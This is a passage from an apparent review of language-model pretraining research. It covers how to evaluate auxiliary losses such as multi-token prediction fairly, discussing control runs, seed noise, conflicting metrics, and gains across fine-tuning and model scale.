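Tuning can also make a comparison unfair. Xin and colleagues found that results varied six to seven times as much across just three widely spaced learning rates as across random seeds. If researchers try five values of λ and report the best, their method gains an advantage by chance alone. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, the best of five equally good settings will score about 0.35 points above the average.

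### Control runs

| Control | What it changes | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Empty labels | Keeps the markers around each label but removes the label | The markers or the new format caused the gain |
| Shuffled labels | Gives each text the label of another text | Any second loss would have helped, whatever its content |
| Extra tokens without content | Adds blank vectors for the model to process | The gain came from more computation per token |
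| Plain distillation | Trains the model to match the same teacher's outputs directly | The gain came from the teacher's knowledge, not the abstract target |
| Repeated seeds | Runs every method several times, including ordinary training | The gain came from chance |

Few studies use more than two or three of these comparisons. For example, Fan and colleagues tested empty markers, and the CoCoMix study tested blank tokens and distillation. Training on shuffled labels can make a model worse, so a model trained on the real labels also has to beat one trained the ordinary way.

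If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of s√(2/n). If s is 0.3 points, a gain of half a point is 1.2 standard errors with one run of each method, 2.0 with three and 2.6 with five. The noise can be much larger, as Czinczoll and colleagues found when their ordinary model's average on the general tests had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across five training runs.

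### Why the measures disagree

Next-token loss averages over every token, while a benchmark may depend on only a few. Suppose an auxiliary loss improves the 1% of tokens that contain answers by 0.5 nats each and worsens all the others by 0.01. The average loss rises by about 0.005 nats, even though the model answers questions better. Probe accuracy can rise without any improvement in next-token loss or benchmark scores, because the model may not use the information that a probe finds.

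Czinczoll and colleagues trained models to predict their own hidden states four tokens ahead. When they added a penalty that made the hidden states at different positions less alike, the three measures gave different results. Probes predicted later tokens more accurately, but perplexity on LAMBADA worsened from 16.3 to 17.5, and the average on the general tests barely changed (40.1 to 40.3).

Teoh's results for the 1.2-billion-parameter models also depend on the measure. The last four rows show scores after further training on mathematics or Python code, without the extra heads.

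| Measure | Ordinary | Multi-token | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on FineWeb-Edu (lower is better) | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average of eight general tests | 56.8 | 56.8 | 57.3 |
| GSM8K | 47.7 | 48.6 | 49.7 |
| MATH-500 | 24.8 | 23.2 | 25.0 |
| HumanEval, 16 attempts | 28.9 | 31.7 | 32.0 |
| MBPP, 16 attempts | 47.8 | 48.3 | 47.9 |

A researcher who looked only at perplexity would reject both auxiliary methods, while one who looked only at HumanEval would adopt either.

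### Do gains survive fine-tuning and scale?

The gain on HumanEval remained after 21 billion tokens of ordinary training on code, which suggests that an auxiliary loss can have a lasting benefit. Czinczoll and colleagues found a similar effect on MBPP with models whose pretraining text was about 10% Python. Before fine-tuning, the ordinarily trained model solved 5.0% of problems within five attempts, and the model trained with multi-token prediction, using a transformer layer per head, solved 4.8%. After fine-tuning, the scores were 11.4% and 13.2%. The lead of the researchers' own method over ordinary training grew from 1.9 points to 5.0. Testing only the pretrained models would have missed much of the benefit.

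At this smaller size, they also tried the learned-summary method of Mahajan and colleagues. It raised the MBPP score after fine-tuning to 15.6%, but did not improve the average on the general tests (40.3, compared with 40.4 for ordinary training).

Teoh's models provide the clearest evidence on scale. The table shows changes relative to ordinary training.

| Parameters | Next-token loss, multi-token | Next-token loss, Soft-MTP | Test average, multi-token | Test average, Soft-MTP |
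|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | +0.048 | +0.046 | −0.58 | −0.51 |
| 332 million | +0.040 | +0.036 | −0.41 | −0.33 |
| 689 million | +0.034 | +0.024 | −0.32 | +0.22 |
| 1.2 billion | +0.030 | +0.016 | +0.05 | +0.56 |

Both methods do better relative to ordinary training as the models grow. However, every model trained on the same 31.5 billion tokens, so the larger ones had less text for each parameter. The trend could mean that auxiliary losses suit larger models, or that they help most when training is short. Training the largest model on several times as much text would help distinguish these explanations. Earlier experiments by Gloeckle and colleagues give some support to the second, because the advantage on school maths disappeared with more training.
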